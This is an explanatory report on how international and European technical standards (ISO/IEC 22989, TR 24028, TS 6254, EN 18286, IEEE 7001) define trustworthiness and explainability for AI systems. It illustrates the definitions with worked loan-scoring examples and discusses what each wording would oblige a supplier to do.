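# How technical standards define explainability, transparency and trustworthiness for AI systems

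## What technical standards are and who writes them for AI

A technical standard is a document in which experts set down an agreed way of making, measuring, describing or managing something, so that people who never meet can work to the same rules. A4 paper and Wi-Fi both depend on standards. Most bodies that publish standards are private associations rather than government agencies. The best known is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a non-governmental organisation in Geneva. It was founded in 1947 and draws on experts from more than 170 member countries, according to iTeh Standards' sales catalogue entry *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*.

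ISO and several other bodies now write standards for artificial intelligence, and some of these standards define words that companies and lawmakers had long used loosely. Roughly, an AI system is explainable if people can understand why it behaved as it did. It is transparent if appropriate information about it reaches the people who need it, and trustworthy if it meets its stakeholders' expectations in a way that someone can verify. The exact wording differs between standards, which matters to anyone who has to meet one. This report examines who chose the wording, whether the bodies mean the same thing by the same word, and what a company would have to do or show before it could call a system explainable. It also examines what auditors look at before issuing a certificate, and whether the standards make AI systems safer or their makers easier to hold to account.

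### How a voluntary document comes to matter

Nobody has to follow a standard merely because it exists. ISO tells its drafters that everyone must obey the law but that using ISO standards is voluntary. It therefore forbids them to include clauses that require compliance with the law or state that the law takes precedence.

Any compulsion to follow a standard comes from outside the document. A hospital buying diagnostic software can require in the contract that the supplier conform to a named standard, which makes the standard's requirements contractual duties. A large customer can get much the same result without such a clause by considering only certified bidders. A legislature can cite a standard in a statute or give a legal advantage to those who follow it.

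The European Union does the last of these with its AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. The Act already applies in part and takes full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025). The first standard written to support it, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026, as CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced. It covers quality management for organisations that provide AI systems. It gained legal effect on 14 October through a Commission decision in the EU's Official Journal, as Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records. Following EN 18286 is still optional, but a company that does so is now legally presumed to meet the matching parts of the Act.

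### Kinds of document, kinds of sentence

People call all of these documents "standards", but ISO reserves the name International Standard for its core publications, which provide rules, guidelines or characteristics for an activity or its results. It issues a technical specification (TS) when the work is still under technical development or when experts cannot yet agree on a full standard. Readers can use a TS immediately and send in comments, and ISO may later turn it into an International Standard. A technical report (TR) only provides information, such as survey data, experimental results or an account of the state of the art.

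The main international document on AI transparency, ISO/IEC 12792 (2025), is an International Standard, while its counterpart on explainability, ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025), is a technical specification. By ISO's description of that type, the explainability document is provisional, either because the techniques are still changing or because the experts could not agree on a full standard. The document type alone does not indicate which reason applies.

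The verb in a sentence determines how binding it is, whatever the document's label. An International Standard can consist entirely of guidance, and a technical specification can contain strict requirements. "Shall" marks a requirement. IEEE, an engineers' association, publishes its own AI standards, and its style guide *Standard language i.e., shall, should, may, and can* defines "shall" to mean that users of a standard may not deviate if they want to conform to it. "Should" marks a recommendation, which a user can decline and still conform. "May" grants permission, and "can" states a possibility. IEEE does not allow "must" in requirements and reserves it for unavoidable situations.

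If a standard contained the clause "The provider shall keep a log of each decision", a provider without logs would be in breach. If the verb were "should", the same provider would conform, though it would have ignored some advice. If the sentence were in a note or an annex marked "informative", it would be there only to help the reader, and nobody could breach it. ISO and IEC fix the English and French verb forms in their drafting rules, and the European bodies do the same for German. KAN (2015), a German commission that represents occupational safety in standardisation, urged committees to choose among these forms carefully, since a careless choice leaves users unsure what the text obliges them to do.

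Auditors base their work on this distinction. Conformity means meeting every mandatory requirement in the binding ("normative") parts of a standard, as *Help & FAQ*, from ISO/TC 154, the ISO committee on business and trade data, stresses. Certification is a written statement by an independent body that a product, process or organisation conforms. Accreditation is a formal finding, usually by a national authority, that the certifying body is competent to certify.

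### What a definition does

*Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC 22989, 2022) provides the basic vocabulary for the field. It has a group of terms related to trustworthiness, and a later chapter with separate entries for explainability and transparency, alongside robustness, reliability, controllability and several more. The definitions contain no "shall", so they impose no requirements, and a company could build a system that nobody understands without breaching any of them.

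A definition in a standard has practical effect only when a requirement uses the defined term. Suppose a bank's contract requires its software supplier to "provide an explanation of every refused loan." If the contract relies on a standard that defines an explanation as a description of the kinds of information the model uses, the supplier can attach the same page to every refusal. If the standard defines it as the factors that changed the result for the applicant concerned, the supplier has to analyse the model's behaviour for each refusal, and may be unable to do so reliably. Nearly all of the requirement's cost and its benefit to the applicant therefore depend on the definition.

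The EU's AI Act requires providers to have a quality management system. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is a prominent management system standard, meaning that it sets requirements for how an organisation runs its processes, not for the product it makes. The European Commission concluded that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 did not match what the Act requires, so it asked for a new standard, which became EN 18286.

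### Why AI models need explaining at all

"Explainability" would hardly need a definition if AI systems were like older software, in which programmers write the rules themselves. If a programmer writes a lending rule such as "refuse if debt repayments exceed 40 per cent of income", anyone who can read the rule can explain why the program refused a loan.

In machine learning, the developer chooses the general form of a model and runs a training procedure, which adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit a large set of examples. Nobody writes the resulting rule by hand. In a neural network, the most common form today, each unit multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function to the next layer of units. A small network with 100 inputs, two layers of 1,000 units each and a single output has 1,103,001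 parameters, while large language models have billions.

Anyone with the model file can inspect all of those parameters, but no single parameter represents a concept like "too much debt". Each parameter's effect depends on the values of the others and on the input, so whatever rule the model follows is spread across all of them. A company could publish its entire model and an applicant still might not understand why they were refused. Disclosing information about a system therefore does not guarantee that anyone can understand its behaviour, which is one reason for standards bodies to treat transparency and explainability as separate properties.

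Developers can respond by choosing a model simple enough to read, such as a short decision tree. More often they keep the complex model and analyse it after training to produce a post-hoc explanation. This can be local, explaining a single output such as the refusal of an applicant, or global, explaining how the model behaves across all the cases it handles.

One common way to build a local explanation is to change the applicant's data slightly, watch how the score moves, and fit a simple formula to the results. If *f*(*x*) is the score for an applicant with data *x*, then for a similar applicant *x′* the formula is

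*f*(*x′*) ≈ *f*(*x*) + *w*₁(*x′*₁ − *x*₁) + … + *w*ₙ(*x′*ₙ − *x*ₙ)

Each *w* shows how strongly one input, such as income or debt, raises or lowers the score for applicants similar to this one. The approximation may fail for less similar applicants, and the values of *w* can be quite different for another applicant.

A global explanation might average such effects over everybody, which can mislead. If having an old bank account adds ten points for half of the applicants who have one and subtracts ten from the other half, the average effect is zero. A global summary built on averages would rank the age of the account as irrelevant, although it may have decided thousands of individual cases. Conversely, a correct local explanation of one refusal does not show whether the model treats a whole group of applicants badly, which a regulator would probably want to know. If a definition refers only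 to "explaining" an AI system, without indicating whether it means one decision or general behaviour, a supplier can choose whichever is easier to explain.

### Who writes the standards for AI

Three sets of bodies produce most of the relevant texts. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 does the international work. JTC 1 is the joint technical committee for information technology run by ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which covers electrical and electronic technology. SC 42 is its subcommittee for artificial intelligence. According to ISO, the subcommittee was created in 2017, the American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat, and Wael Diab chairs it until the end of 2027. JTC 1 set it up as a "systems integration entity", which means it writes its own standards and also advises other ISO and IEC committees that cover products now containing AI. Its partner committees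 cover medical equipment, railways, lifts and cinematography, among others, so a definition agreed in SC 42 can spread to standards in many other fields.

In July 2026, SC 42 had 44 published standards and 48 under development, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Portail Qualité, the Luxembourg government's portal on standards. The 44 include technical specifications, such as the one on explainability, and a technical report on environmental sustainability, so fewer than 44 are full International Standards.

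The IEEE Standards Association, which produces the Wi-Fi standards, is part of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional association that started in the United States and now has members worldwide. Its best-known contribution to the vocabulary of AI is IEEE 7001 (2021), a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems that grades transparency in levels. IEEE works independently of ISO and IEC but has a formal liaison with SC 42, as does the European Commission.

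In Europe, AI standards are the responsibility of CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, and CENELEC, its electrotechnical counterpart. They set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The scope statement in iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21* commits the committee, unlike SC 42, to meeting European market and societal needs and to underpinning EU legislation, "policies, principles, and values". JTC 21 must also consider adopting international standards, and it does. For example, its catalogue includes a technical specification on treating unwanted bias in machine learning, and SC 42 had already published one on the same subject. Where the international text does not fit EU law, as with ISO/IEC 42001, JTC 21 writes its own.

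In July 2026, Portail Qualité reported that JTC 21 had published 18 standards and had 35 under development. This total, too, overstates the committee's progress. Of the five published documents that Portail Qualité lists as major, three are technical reports and only two are European Standards: EN 18286 and a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists. The texts on risk management, data quality, transparency and human oversight that the AI Act's main product requirements call for were all still drafts at that date, as their "prEN" prefix shows.

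The documents below are those most directly relevant to explainability, transparency and trustworthiness, plus the two quality and management standards that organisations are most likely to encounter.

| Document | Written by | Kind | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989:2022 | SC 42 | International Standard | AI concepts and terms |
| ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | SC 42 | International Standard | AI management systems |
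| ISO/IEC 12792:2025 | SC 42 | International Standard | Taxonomy of information for transparency |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025 | SC 42 | Technical specification | Explainability and interpretability |
| IEEE 7001-2021 | IEEE | IEEE standard | Transparency of autonomous systems |
| EN 18286:2026 | JTC 21 | European Standard | Quality management under the AI Act |
| prEN 18229-2 | JTC 21 | Draft European Standard (July 2026) | Transparency |

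The European programme follows a list of ten areas in which the European Commission requested standards for the AI Act. The list includes transparency towards users, human oversight, logging, accuracy and robustness, but neither explainability nor trustworthiness is a separate item. However, JTC 21 uses the title "AI trustworthiness framework" for its drafts on logging, transparency and human oversight.

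## How ISO/IEC standards define trustworthiness

ISO/IEC standards define trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". The phrase entered AI standards through a 2020 technical report, ISO/IEC's *Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (TR 24028). An advisory group serving the whole of information technology had proposed it in 2019, after asking other committees how they treated trustworthiness and identifying what their answers had in common (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026). The definition had to suit cloud services and sensor networks as well as models that assess loan applications, which helps explain why it is so general.

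TR 24028 is a technical report, so it sets no requirements to conform to. India has since adopted it word for word, according to the foreword of the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Overview of Trustworthiness in Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

### What each part requires

TR 24028 distinguishes trust, the degree of confidence a user or other stakeholder has that a system will behave as intended, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the system itself. The two do not always match. People are tempted to rely on very reliable systems, such as those in aviation, in situations the systems cannot handle, while unreliability discourages people from using electronic health records. A survey showing that customers trust a product is therefore not evidence that the product is trustworthy.

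The "ability" can belong to a service, a product, a technology, data or, in the context of governance, an organisation. The drafters also describe trustworthiness as both an ongoing organisational process and a "non-functional requirement", which concerns how well a system works rather than what it does. A company that calls its AI trustworthy might mean that it runs its development carefully or that the finished system behaves well, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the other.

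A "stakeholder" is any individual, group or organisation that can affect a decision or activity, be affected by it, or perceive itself to be affected. This includes a refused loan applicant and society at large. The drafters chose this breadth deliberately, noting that some stakeholders may not know that the system exists. That fits badly with the rest of the definition of trustworthiness, because people who do not know that software is screening their applications expect nothing of it. One could assume that they expect fair treatment in general, but then somebody else has to decide what they would have expected of the software.

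TR 24028 does not define "expectations", although it defines 49 other terms, and its definition of trustworthiness does not require expectations to be reasonable, informed or lawful. The report advises suppliers to be clear about what a system can realistically do, including the range of inputs it handles reliably and how certain its outputs are, so that people do not lose trust when it fails to meet "unrealistic expectations". This is sensible advice about exaggerated marketing, but a supplier whose system falls short can either improve the system or persuade people to expect less, and the definition does not distinguish between them.

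"Verifiable" is the most technical word in the definition. Verification means using objective evidence to confirm that a system fulfils specified requirements. An auditor cannot verify that a bank treats applicants fairly until someone turns fairness into a specified requirement, for example that approval rates for men and women with the same income and debts differ by no more than two percentage points. The definition does not specify who should do this. It also does not require an independent checker, so a supplier's own test team could produce the evidence. Read literally, it requires only that a check be possible, not that anyone carry one out.

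TR 24028 distinguishes verification, which confirms that a system meets its specification, from validation, which confirms that it suits its intended use. The notes to the definition of trustworthiness refer only to verification. A system can pass verification even if its specification omits something that applicants care about.

### Examples without thresholds

A note to the definition lists twelve characteristics of trustworthiness: reliability, availability, resilience, security, privacy, safety, accountability, transparency, integrity, authenticity, quality and usability. The list is introduced with "for instance", so these are only examples, and according to another note, the characteristics that apply depend on the sector, product and technology. Meeting all twelve is therefore not enough to make a supplier trustworthy, and a supplier may not need all of them. The list omits fairness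 and explainability, although the report discusses both elsewhere as contributors to trustworthiness.

The note sets no minimum for any characteristic, and the scope clause of TR 24028 excludes "the specification of levels of trustworthiness". Nobody can therefore use the report to show that one system is more trustworthy than another, or trustworthy enough for a hospital. This fits poorly with the introduction to ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), the vocabulary standard, which presents shared concepts as a way for buyers to compare products on properties "like trustworthiness". Buyers can compare availability, for example, by hours of downtime, but to compare trustworthiness as a whole they must first choose the characteristics and decide how much each one matters.

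### How the wording changed

The definition has hardly changed since 2020. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a working page from one of the AI subcommittee's groups, shows the version in ISO/IEC 22989 next to the one in TR 24028. The source note in ISO/IEC 22989 lists only two changes, the removal of a possessive and the replacement of a comma with "and". ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness — Vocabulary* (TS 5723, 2022), which covers information technology generally, restores the possessive, but its notes differ more than the definition does.

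| Document | Wording | Characteristics named | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TR 24028 (2020) | "stakeholders' expectations" | 12 | |
| ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) | "stakeholder expectations" | The same 12 | Punctuation |
| TS 5723 (2022) | "stakeholders' expectations" | 15, adding accuracy, controllability and robustness | Applies to organisations without the limit to "the context of governance"; adds a note on verifiability |

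According to the new note in TS 5723, verifiability includes being measurable and demonstrable by objective evidence. A supplier's assurances alone are therefore insufficient, but the note does not specify who should do the measuring or what result is good enough.

The definitions of the component terms changed more than the definition of trustworthiness itself. In TR 24028, safety is freedom from risk "which is not tolerable", so a system can be safe while posing risks that someone has judged tolerable. In TS 5723, a safe system does not, under defined conditions, endanger life, health, property or the environment. ISO/IEC 22989 defines robustness as maintaining performance under "any circumstances", which no real system could do, while TS 5723 uses the weaker "a variety of circumstances". Accountability first meant that an action could be traced to whoever performed it, and later meant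 being answerable for the action. A contract that requires "trustworthiness" without naming the document could be read with any of these meanings.

ISO/IEC 22989 is probably the safest source of definitions for an AI contract. The subcommittee's working page marks the definitions in TR 24028 as early working versions that are now deprecated. The European edition of ISO/IEC 22989, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2023), records that CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard without modification in June 2023. Their rules oblige standards bodies in 34 countries to adopt it as a national standard.

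The wider vocabulary is still changing. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, a draft of ISO/IEC 31303, a general standard on trustworthiness concepts, was out for ballot in October 2026. The working group developing it also decided that year to look for gaps between the vocabularies of its projects and to investigate whether users need guidelines for putting trustworthiness into practice.

### From a property to a measurement

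ISO/IEC's *Quality model for AI systems* (ISO/IEC 25059, 2023) comes closest to making trustworthiness measurable. It extends SQuaRE, an older family of software quality standards that divide quality into characteristics, and then into sub-characteristics narrow enough to measure. Most of its definitions begin "degree to which", so they describe an amount, whereas ISO/IEC 22989 usually describes a property that a system has or lacks.

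The model divides quality into product quality, which concerns the system itself, and quality in use, which concerns what happens when people use it. The 2023 edition extends the older list of product qualities to include robustness, transparency, the ability to adapt to new data, and two kinds of human control. User controllability is the degree to which a user can intervene appropriately and in time. Intervenability is the degree to which an operator can step in to prevent harm. An evaluator could measure intervenability by timing how long the system takes to reach a safe state after a stop command.

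The standard also changes the account of functional correctness, the degree to which a system gives correct results, because people expect a machine learning model to make some errors. The choice of measure therefore matters. Suppose a lender tests a model on 10,000 past loans and it predicts 93 per cent of the outcomes correctly. If 93 per cent of those borrowers repaid, a program that predicted repayment for everybody would have scored the same without identifying a single default. For this reason, the standard calls for careful measurement of both correctness and incorrectness, and refers evaluators to other documents for suitable measures.

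ISO/IEC 25059 does not set pass marks, so buyers state their own requirements and can use its quality model to check that they have not missed a characteristic. A companion document, ISO/IEC TS 25058 (2024), gives guidance on evaluating AI systems. Its planned replacement, ISO/IEC's *Measurement and guidance for quality evaluation of AI systems*, will include a set of quality measures.

Some parts of trustworthiness are hard to measure this way. The drafters acknowledge that more adaptability is not always better, since a system that learns from its own earlier decisions can reinforce its mistakes. "Societal and ethical risk mitigation" is formally a single degree, but its note includes fairness, privacy, respect for the rule of law, labour practices, and transparency and explainability. No single measurement could cover all of these. The standard mentions explainability in that note and,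 under transparency, as something that transparency can assist, but does not make it a separate characteristic.

A second edition is in preparation. Voting on the draft, CEN's *Quality models for AI systems* (2025), closed in March 2026, and CEN's catalogue gives July 2027 as the publication date. The draft follows the latest SQuaRE standards, which make safety a main characteristic, with sub-characteristics such as failing safely and warning of hazards. It also adds a model for AI services, which covers how well a provider can trace a service's outcomes to users' needs and adapt or customise the service.

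The draft's other main addition, environmental sustainability, may be hard to apply as defined. The drafters define it as a state in which the ecosystem and its functions are maintained for present and future generations, which no test of a piece of software could establish. An evaluator could measure energy used per thousand decisions, but would have to choose that measure without guidance from the definition.

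### A lender and an applicant

Suppose a bank plans to make 5,000 loans and is choosing between two systems. It forecasts 150 defaults (3 per cent) with a neural network and 200 (4 per cent) with a simple scorecard, which adds up points for factors such as income and debts. The bank expects its system to keep defaults below 3.5 per cent. Applicants expect every refusal letter to state the factors that actually decided their case. The scorecard can do this by listing where the applicant lost points. Suppose also that the network cannot reliably identify the deciding factors.

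Both expectations are verifiable, because the bank's accounts will show the defaults and an auditor can compare a sample of letters with the system's workings. The network meets the bank's expectation and fails the applicants', while the scorecard does the reverse. The definition uses the plural "stakeholders" but does not specify whether a system must satisfy all of them. Both systems are trustworthy if satisfying some stakeholders is enough, and neither is if a system must satisfy them all.

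Under this definition, the applicants count as stakeholders even though they are not buying the software, and the bank needs evidence before it can call either system trustworthy. TR 24028 adds that it is not enough to refer to "trustworthy AI" without specifying who trusts whom, and in what aspects of development and use. If the bank followed this advice, it would give an accurate and useful description of the network as trustworthy to the lender for predicting defaults but untrustworthy to applicants for giving reasons.

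The definition contains no rule for deciding whose expectation should prevail. The drafters hoped that a shared vocabulary would help stakeholders understand such differences and look for a resolution, but applicants have little bargaining power if the bank won't look for one. A law could give their expectation priority. Without one, the bank could remove the conflict by announcing that refusal letters will contain only general reasons. Once applicants expected nothing more, the same network would meet everyone's expectations.

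### Objections to the definition

Some philosophers hold that trust is a relation between agents, so a machine cannot be trustworthy. Annette Baier's 1986 essay "Trust and Antitrust" distinguished trusting someone from merely relying on them. People who trust someone count on that person's good will and can feel betrayed, while a person whose shelf collapses is only disappointed. On this view, software can be reliable but has no good will to count on. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the EU's expert group on AI, argued in 2019 that only humans can be trustworthy and that "trustworthy AI" was a marketing story.

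The human concept of trustworthiness does not carry over easily to AI systems. TR 24028 borrows a scheme of ability, integrity and benevolence from a 2007 study of trust and job performance. Ability transfers easily, since a system either finds the tumour in a scan or misses it. TR 24028 first describes integrity as respect for moral principles, but the attributes it lists under integrity include completeness, accuracy and consistency, which a dishonest company's database could have. Benevolence becomes the extent to which people believe that the system does good, which describes the people rather than the system. The term "trustworthy system" could be defended as shorthand for a system, and a company behind it, that people are right to rely on. This answers much of the objection, but customers who see the word on a product may not read it that way.

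The reference to expectations causes more practical trouble. People who have received unexplained refusals for years may expect nothing better, so a system that gives no reasons would meet their expectations. Expectations can also be unjust. A landlord who wants tenant-screening software to reject applicants from a particular ethnic group is a stakeholder, and it would be easy to verify that the software does what he expects. The rejected applicants are stakeholders too, but the definition doesn't give their expectations priority.

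Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, writing in *Regulation & Governance*, argue that the EU's AI Act conflates the trustworthiness of AI with the acceptability of its risks. They consider this account of trust too simple, and warn that people's trust in AI systems may not match how trustworthy the systems are. The same conflation is possible under TR 24028, which defines safety in terms of tolerable risk and recommends risk management as a way to make products trustworthy, with decisions based on the organisation's objectives and "its risk tolerance". Under this approach, the bank would decide how much risk of a wrongful refusal its applicants should bear, unless a law or contract prevented it.

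The best defence of the standards' approach is that an auditor can only check what evidence can show. Two auditors with the same test data and the same requirement should reach the same answer, but they could disagree indefinitely about whether a system is benevolent. The annex to TR 24028 similarly describes much of the existing work on technology ethics as too high-level to help people determine how far to trust a particular product.

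This is a good argument for requiring verifiability, but it does not justify leaving the expectations unspecified. A definition could require evidence and also set a minimum that an auditor could test, such as a ban on rejecting people for their ethnicity. The reply was somewhat ahead of practice in 2020, because quantifiable measures for building trust in AI were "yet to be established", according to the report's own conclusions. The quality model and its companion documents have since filled part of that gap.

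### The EU expert group's alternative

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI did set a minimum. Its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) says that trustworthy AI must be lawful, ethical and robust. From this the group derived seven requirements, including human oversight, privacy, transparency, non-discrimination and accountability. TR 24028 lists the group's December 2018 draft in its bibliography.

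The landlord's software would fail the group's test because it is unlawful, whatever the landlord expects. Under the ISO/IEC definition, lawfulness matters only if a stakeholder expects it. TR 24028 lists governments among the stakeholders, so a regulator's expectation counts, but the definition doesn't give it priority over the landlord's. ISO would have had difficulty copying the group's lawfulness condition because it has a rule against clauses that require compliance with the law.

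The guidelines are harder to audit because their assessment list has questions for a company to consider but no pass marks, and they leave conflicts between principles to reasoned deliberation. They would not settle the bank's choice either. The group's principle of explicability clearly supports the applicants' claim to reasons, but the scorecard would also lead to 50 more defaults, and the principle of preventing harm covers the borrowers who default.

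## How ISO/IEC standards define explainability

Two current ISO/IEC documents define explainability differently. ISO/IEC 22989, the vocabulary standard, has defined the term since 2022, and ISO/IEC TS 6254, the technical specification on explainability, added its own definition in 2025. A refusal letter meant to tell applicants which factors decided their case could therefore satisfy one definition but not the other.

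### Two definitions, word by word

ISO/IEC 22989 defines an explainable system as one that can "express important factors influencing the AI system results" so that humans understand them. According to a note to the definition, reproduced on the working page of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, explainability is meant to answer the question "Why?" without arguing that the system took the best course of action.

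*Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (ISO/IEC TS 6254, September 2025) gives the later definition, in which an explainable system enables "a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour".

The word "express" in ISO/IEC 22989 suggests that the system itself puts something into words, numbers or pictures. "Enables", the word used in TS 6254, is looser, and according to a note, explainability methods include those that let people work out an interpretation for themselves. If a lender uses a scoring formula short enough to print on a card, anyone who reads the card can see why the lender refused a loan. This satisfies TS 6254, but it is doubtful whether the system has "expressed" anything in the sense of ISO/IEC 22989.

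The definition of explainability in ISO/IEC 22989 refers only to "humans", so an explanation that nobody but a lender's data scientists can follow might qualify. TS 6254 defines explainability relative to a particular audience, which means a system can be explainable to data scientists but not to loan applicants. The definition does not specify who chooses the audience, so a buyer who cares about applicants would have to name them in the contract.

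"Behaviour" seems to be a broader term than "results". TS 6254 applies it to any observable effect of how a system decides, including a single decision, a relationship between several decisions, and a statistical property of all of them. If a lender's system approves 70 per cent of men and 50 per cent of women, that gap is behaviour, and an explainable system should let the chosen audience understand the reasons for it. *Explainability of artificial intelligence systems*, an article from the French telecoms company Orange, adopts the definition in ISO/IEC 22989 but suggests widening it in this direction.

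The most important difference is that ISO/IEC 22989 refers to "important factors" and TS 6254 refers to "reasons". The word "influencing" in ISO/IEC 22989 means that the factors must have affected the result, although the definition sets no threshold for importance. TS 6254 does not require reasons to have affected the result. Its overview states that "Reasons are rationales or justifications", and a justification, as the specification defines it, need not have had any effect. The final draft that ISO/IEC (2025) circulated in March 2025 used the same definitions.

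TS 6254 copies its definitions of "stakeholder" and "AI system" from ISO/IEC 22989, so the drafters chose to define explainability differently. ISO/IEC 22989 is also still changing. ISO/IEC (2026) refers to a corrected version of December 2025, and a draft amendment on generative AI, ISO/IEC (2025), is due for publication in March 2027. As with trustworthiness, a contract should therefore name the document and version.

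### Interpretability

TS 6254 has both "explainability" and "interpretability" in its title but treats them as one concept. It acknowledges that some people call this concept interpretability and use "explainability" for something else, but it does not make that distinction. It uses one umbrella term to help organisations meet regulatory requirements "labelled one way or another".

An earlier ISO/IEC report on software testing, TR 29119-11 (2020), distinguished explainability from interpretability. It defined explainability as the level of understanding of how a system came up with a given result, and interpretability as the level of understanding of how the underlying technology works. SC 42's working page marks both definitions as deprecated and lists no newer definition of interpretability.

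Many practitioners still make a similar distinction. In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), an interview study, participants in 10 of 15 interviews took interpretability to mean understanding the model itself, including its inner workings, regardless of any specific output. Participants saw explainability as the broader term. One wanted an actual definition for tools that affect people's lives.

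Organisations that share a definition do not always use the terms in the same way. ITI (2022), a technology industry association, adopted the ISO/IEC 22989 definition in its *Policy Principles for Enabling Transparency of AI Systems* for the sake of alignment. It then suggested thinking of explainability as more about "the how" and interpretability as more about the cause of a decision, which is hard to reconcile with ISO/IEC's note that explainability answers "Why?". BSI, the UK's national standards body, announced TS 6254 under the name "Making AI Systems Decision-Making Transparent", although the specification expressly excludes transparency from its concept of explainability.

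### From a factor to an explanation

TS 6254 builds its definition of an explanation from several smaller terms, which are easiest to follow with a model simple enough to calculate by hand. Suppose a lender scores each applicant as follows and approves anyone with 3 points or more:

score = income in €10,000s − 2 × missed payments + 0.5 × years at current address

Ines earns €40,000, has missed two payments and has lived at her address for two years. She scores 4 − 4 + 1 = 1, so the lender refuses her.

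A *factor* is information the system uses that can affect its decision. Income, missed payments and years at the address are factors here, but Ines's savings are not, because the formula does not use them.

A *cause* is any circumstance that can lead to a given decision. It can be the value of a factor, such as two missed payments, or the way the system analyses that factor, such as subtracting two points for each missed payment. It can also be the absence of a criterion. If Ines missed her payments while she was in hospital, one cause of the decision to refuse her may be that the formula has no allowance for illness.

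A *rationale* is the information, or the analysis of it, on which the system bases decisions. For a single decision, it identifies one or more causes that actually affected the process. A *justification* is information sufficient to choose a particular decision from the possible outcomes. According to a note, a justification involves no assumption about which causes affected the system.

An *explanation* is the result of expressing a rationale or justification in a way that humans can understand. An *interpretation* is the result of a human understanding that rationale or justification, either through an explanation or by direct observation. If the lender writes Ines a clear letter and she never opens it, there is an explanation but no interpretation.

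### Four statements about one refusal

To explain a score, the lender needs something to compare it with. Suppose the average applicant earns €40,000, has missed 0.5 payments and has spent four years at the same address. That applicant scores 4 − 1 + 2 = 5, four points more than Ines. Her income is average, so it contributes nothing to the gap. Her missed payments contribute −2 × (2 − 0.5) = −3, and her shorter residence contributes 0.5 × (2 − 4) = −1.

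The lender could put any of the following sentences in her letter. The definitions apply to systems rather than sentences, so the table shows whether each sentence gives the kind of information an explainable system has to supply.

| Statement | ISO/IEC 22989 | TS 6254 |
|---|---|---|
| "Compared with the average applicant, you lost 3 points for missed payments and 1 for your time at your address." | Satisfies it | Satisfies it as a rationale |
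| "With one missed payment fewer, we would have approved your loan." | Probably satisfies it, though it names only one factor | Satisfies it as a rationale |
| "We refuse anyone with two missed payments." | Doubtful, because it names an important factor but gives a false rule | Satisfies it as a justification, on the most natural reading |
| "Your savings are too low." | Fails, because savings had no influence | Unclear |

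The first two statements are true of the formula. With one fewer missed payment, Ines would have 4 − 2 + 1 = 3 points, which is just enough. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) also uses a refused loan as an example, and counts both the weight of each factor and answers to "what if" questions as explanations. The "what if" statement is selective, because Ines would also have reached 3 points with €20,000 more income or four more years at her address.

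The third statement gives the right decision for Ines, but the lender has no such rule. Omar has the same payment record and has also lived at his address for two years, but he earns €60,000, so he scores 6 − 4 + 1 = 3 and gets his loan. If "sufficient" means sufficient for the model to refuse, the statement fails as a justification, because the model approved Omar despite two missed payments. If it means that a reader who accepts the statement has enough information to choose refusal, the statement passes. The definition does not specify whether the model or the reader makes the choice, but the note that a justification involves no assumption about what affected the system favours the second reading.

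Under that reading, the statement about savings might give sufficient information, because somebody could well decide to refuse Ines over her savings. But the note also describes a justification as identifying relevant "causes", and savings cannot cause this system to refuse anyone. A supplier and a customer could therefore each use the text to defend their position.

A rationale can also mislead, because it has to identify only "one or more causes". The lender could truthfully tell Ines that her short time at her address counted against her, but even if she had lived there for the average four years, she would have scored 2 and still been refused. An average payment record would have raised her score to 4, and she would have received the loan. ISO/IEC 22989 is stricter here, because a letter that omits the missed payments does not express the important factors.

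### Whether a justification should count

There is a reasonable case for accepting justifications. TS 6254 notes that people who use AI systems at work often need to justify their own actions to others, and gives the example of a doctor who has to tell a patient about a serious illness. If a neural network detects a tumour in a scan, the doctor can point to features that meet the ordinary medical criteria for the diagnosis, whether or not the network relied on them. A colleague can then check whether the diagnosis is right, which matters more to the patient than how the network reached it.

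The specification also accepts that different people need different information. A developer can change the system, so they benefit from details of its inner workings that an applicant may not understand. An explanation for the applicant can focus on things they understand and control, and can favour ease of understanding over faithfulness to the inner workings. This supports giving Ines the statement about one fewer missed payment, which is simple and true, but it is a weak reason to invent a rule.

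The overview gives three examples of what explainability should help people do: identify the causes of an incorrect decision, ensure that a decision was taken for the right reasons, and strengthen confidence in the system. The first two require a rationale. If the lender's model had secretly penalised Ines for living in a district with many immigrants, the statement about missed payments would still have justified the refusal while hiding the discrimination. It might also have wrongly strengthened her confidence in the lender. An annex to the specification covers the risk of overly persuasive explanations.

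The sentence that allows justifications is in the overview, not in the definition of explainability, and "reasons" is not a defined term. A contract that copies only the definition would leave "reasons" with its everyday meaning, which most people probably take to be whatever actually led to the decision. A buyer who wants to be certain can require a rationale by name and specify that it include every factor large enough to have changed the result.

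### Closed boxes, opaque boxes and two ways to check

TS 6254 has separate terms for the two reasons people call a system a "black box". With a *closed box*, outsiders can obtain only the outputs through software. An *opaque box* lacks intrinsic interpretability, meaning that its criteria and decision process are not intelligible from its structure or content.

Ines's lender could offer its formula as an online service that returns only "approve" or "refuse". The service would be closed but not opaque, since anyone who saw the formula would understand it. A large neural network whose developer publishes all the parameters is open but opaque. A law or contract that bans "black boxes" should therefore specify whether it means closed systems or opaque ones.

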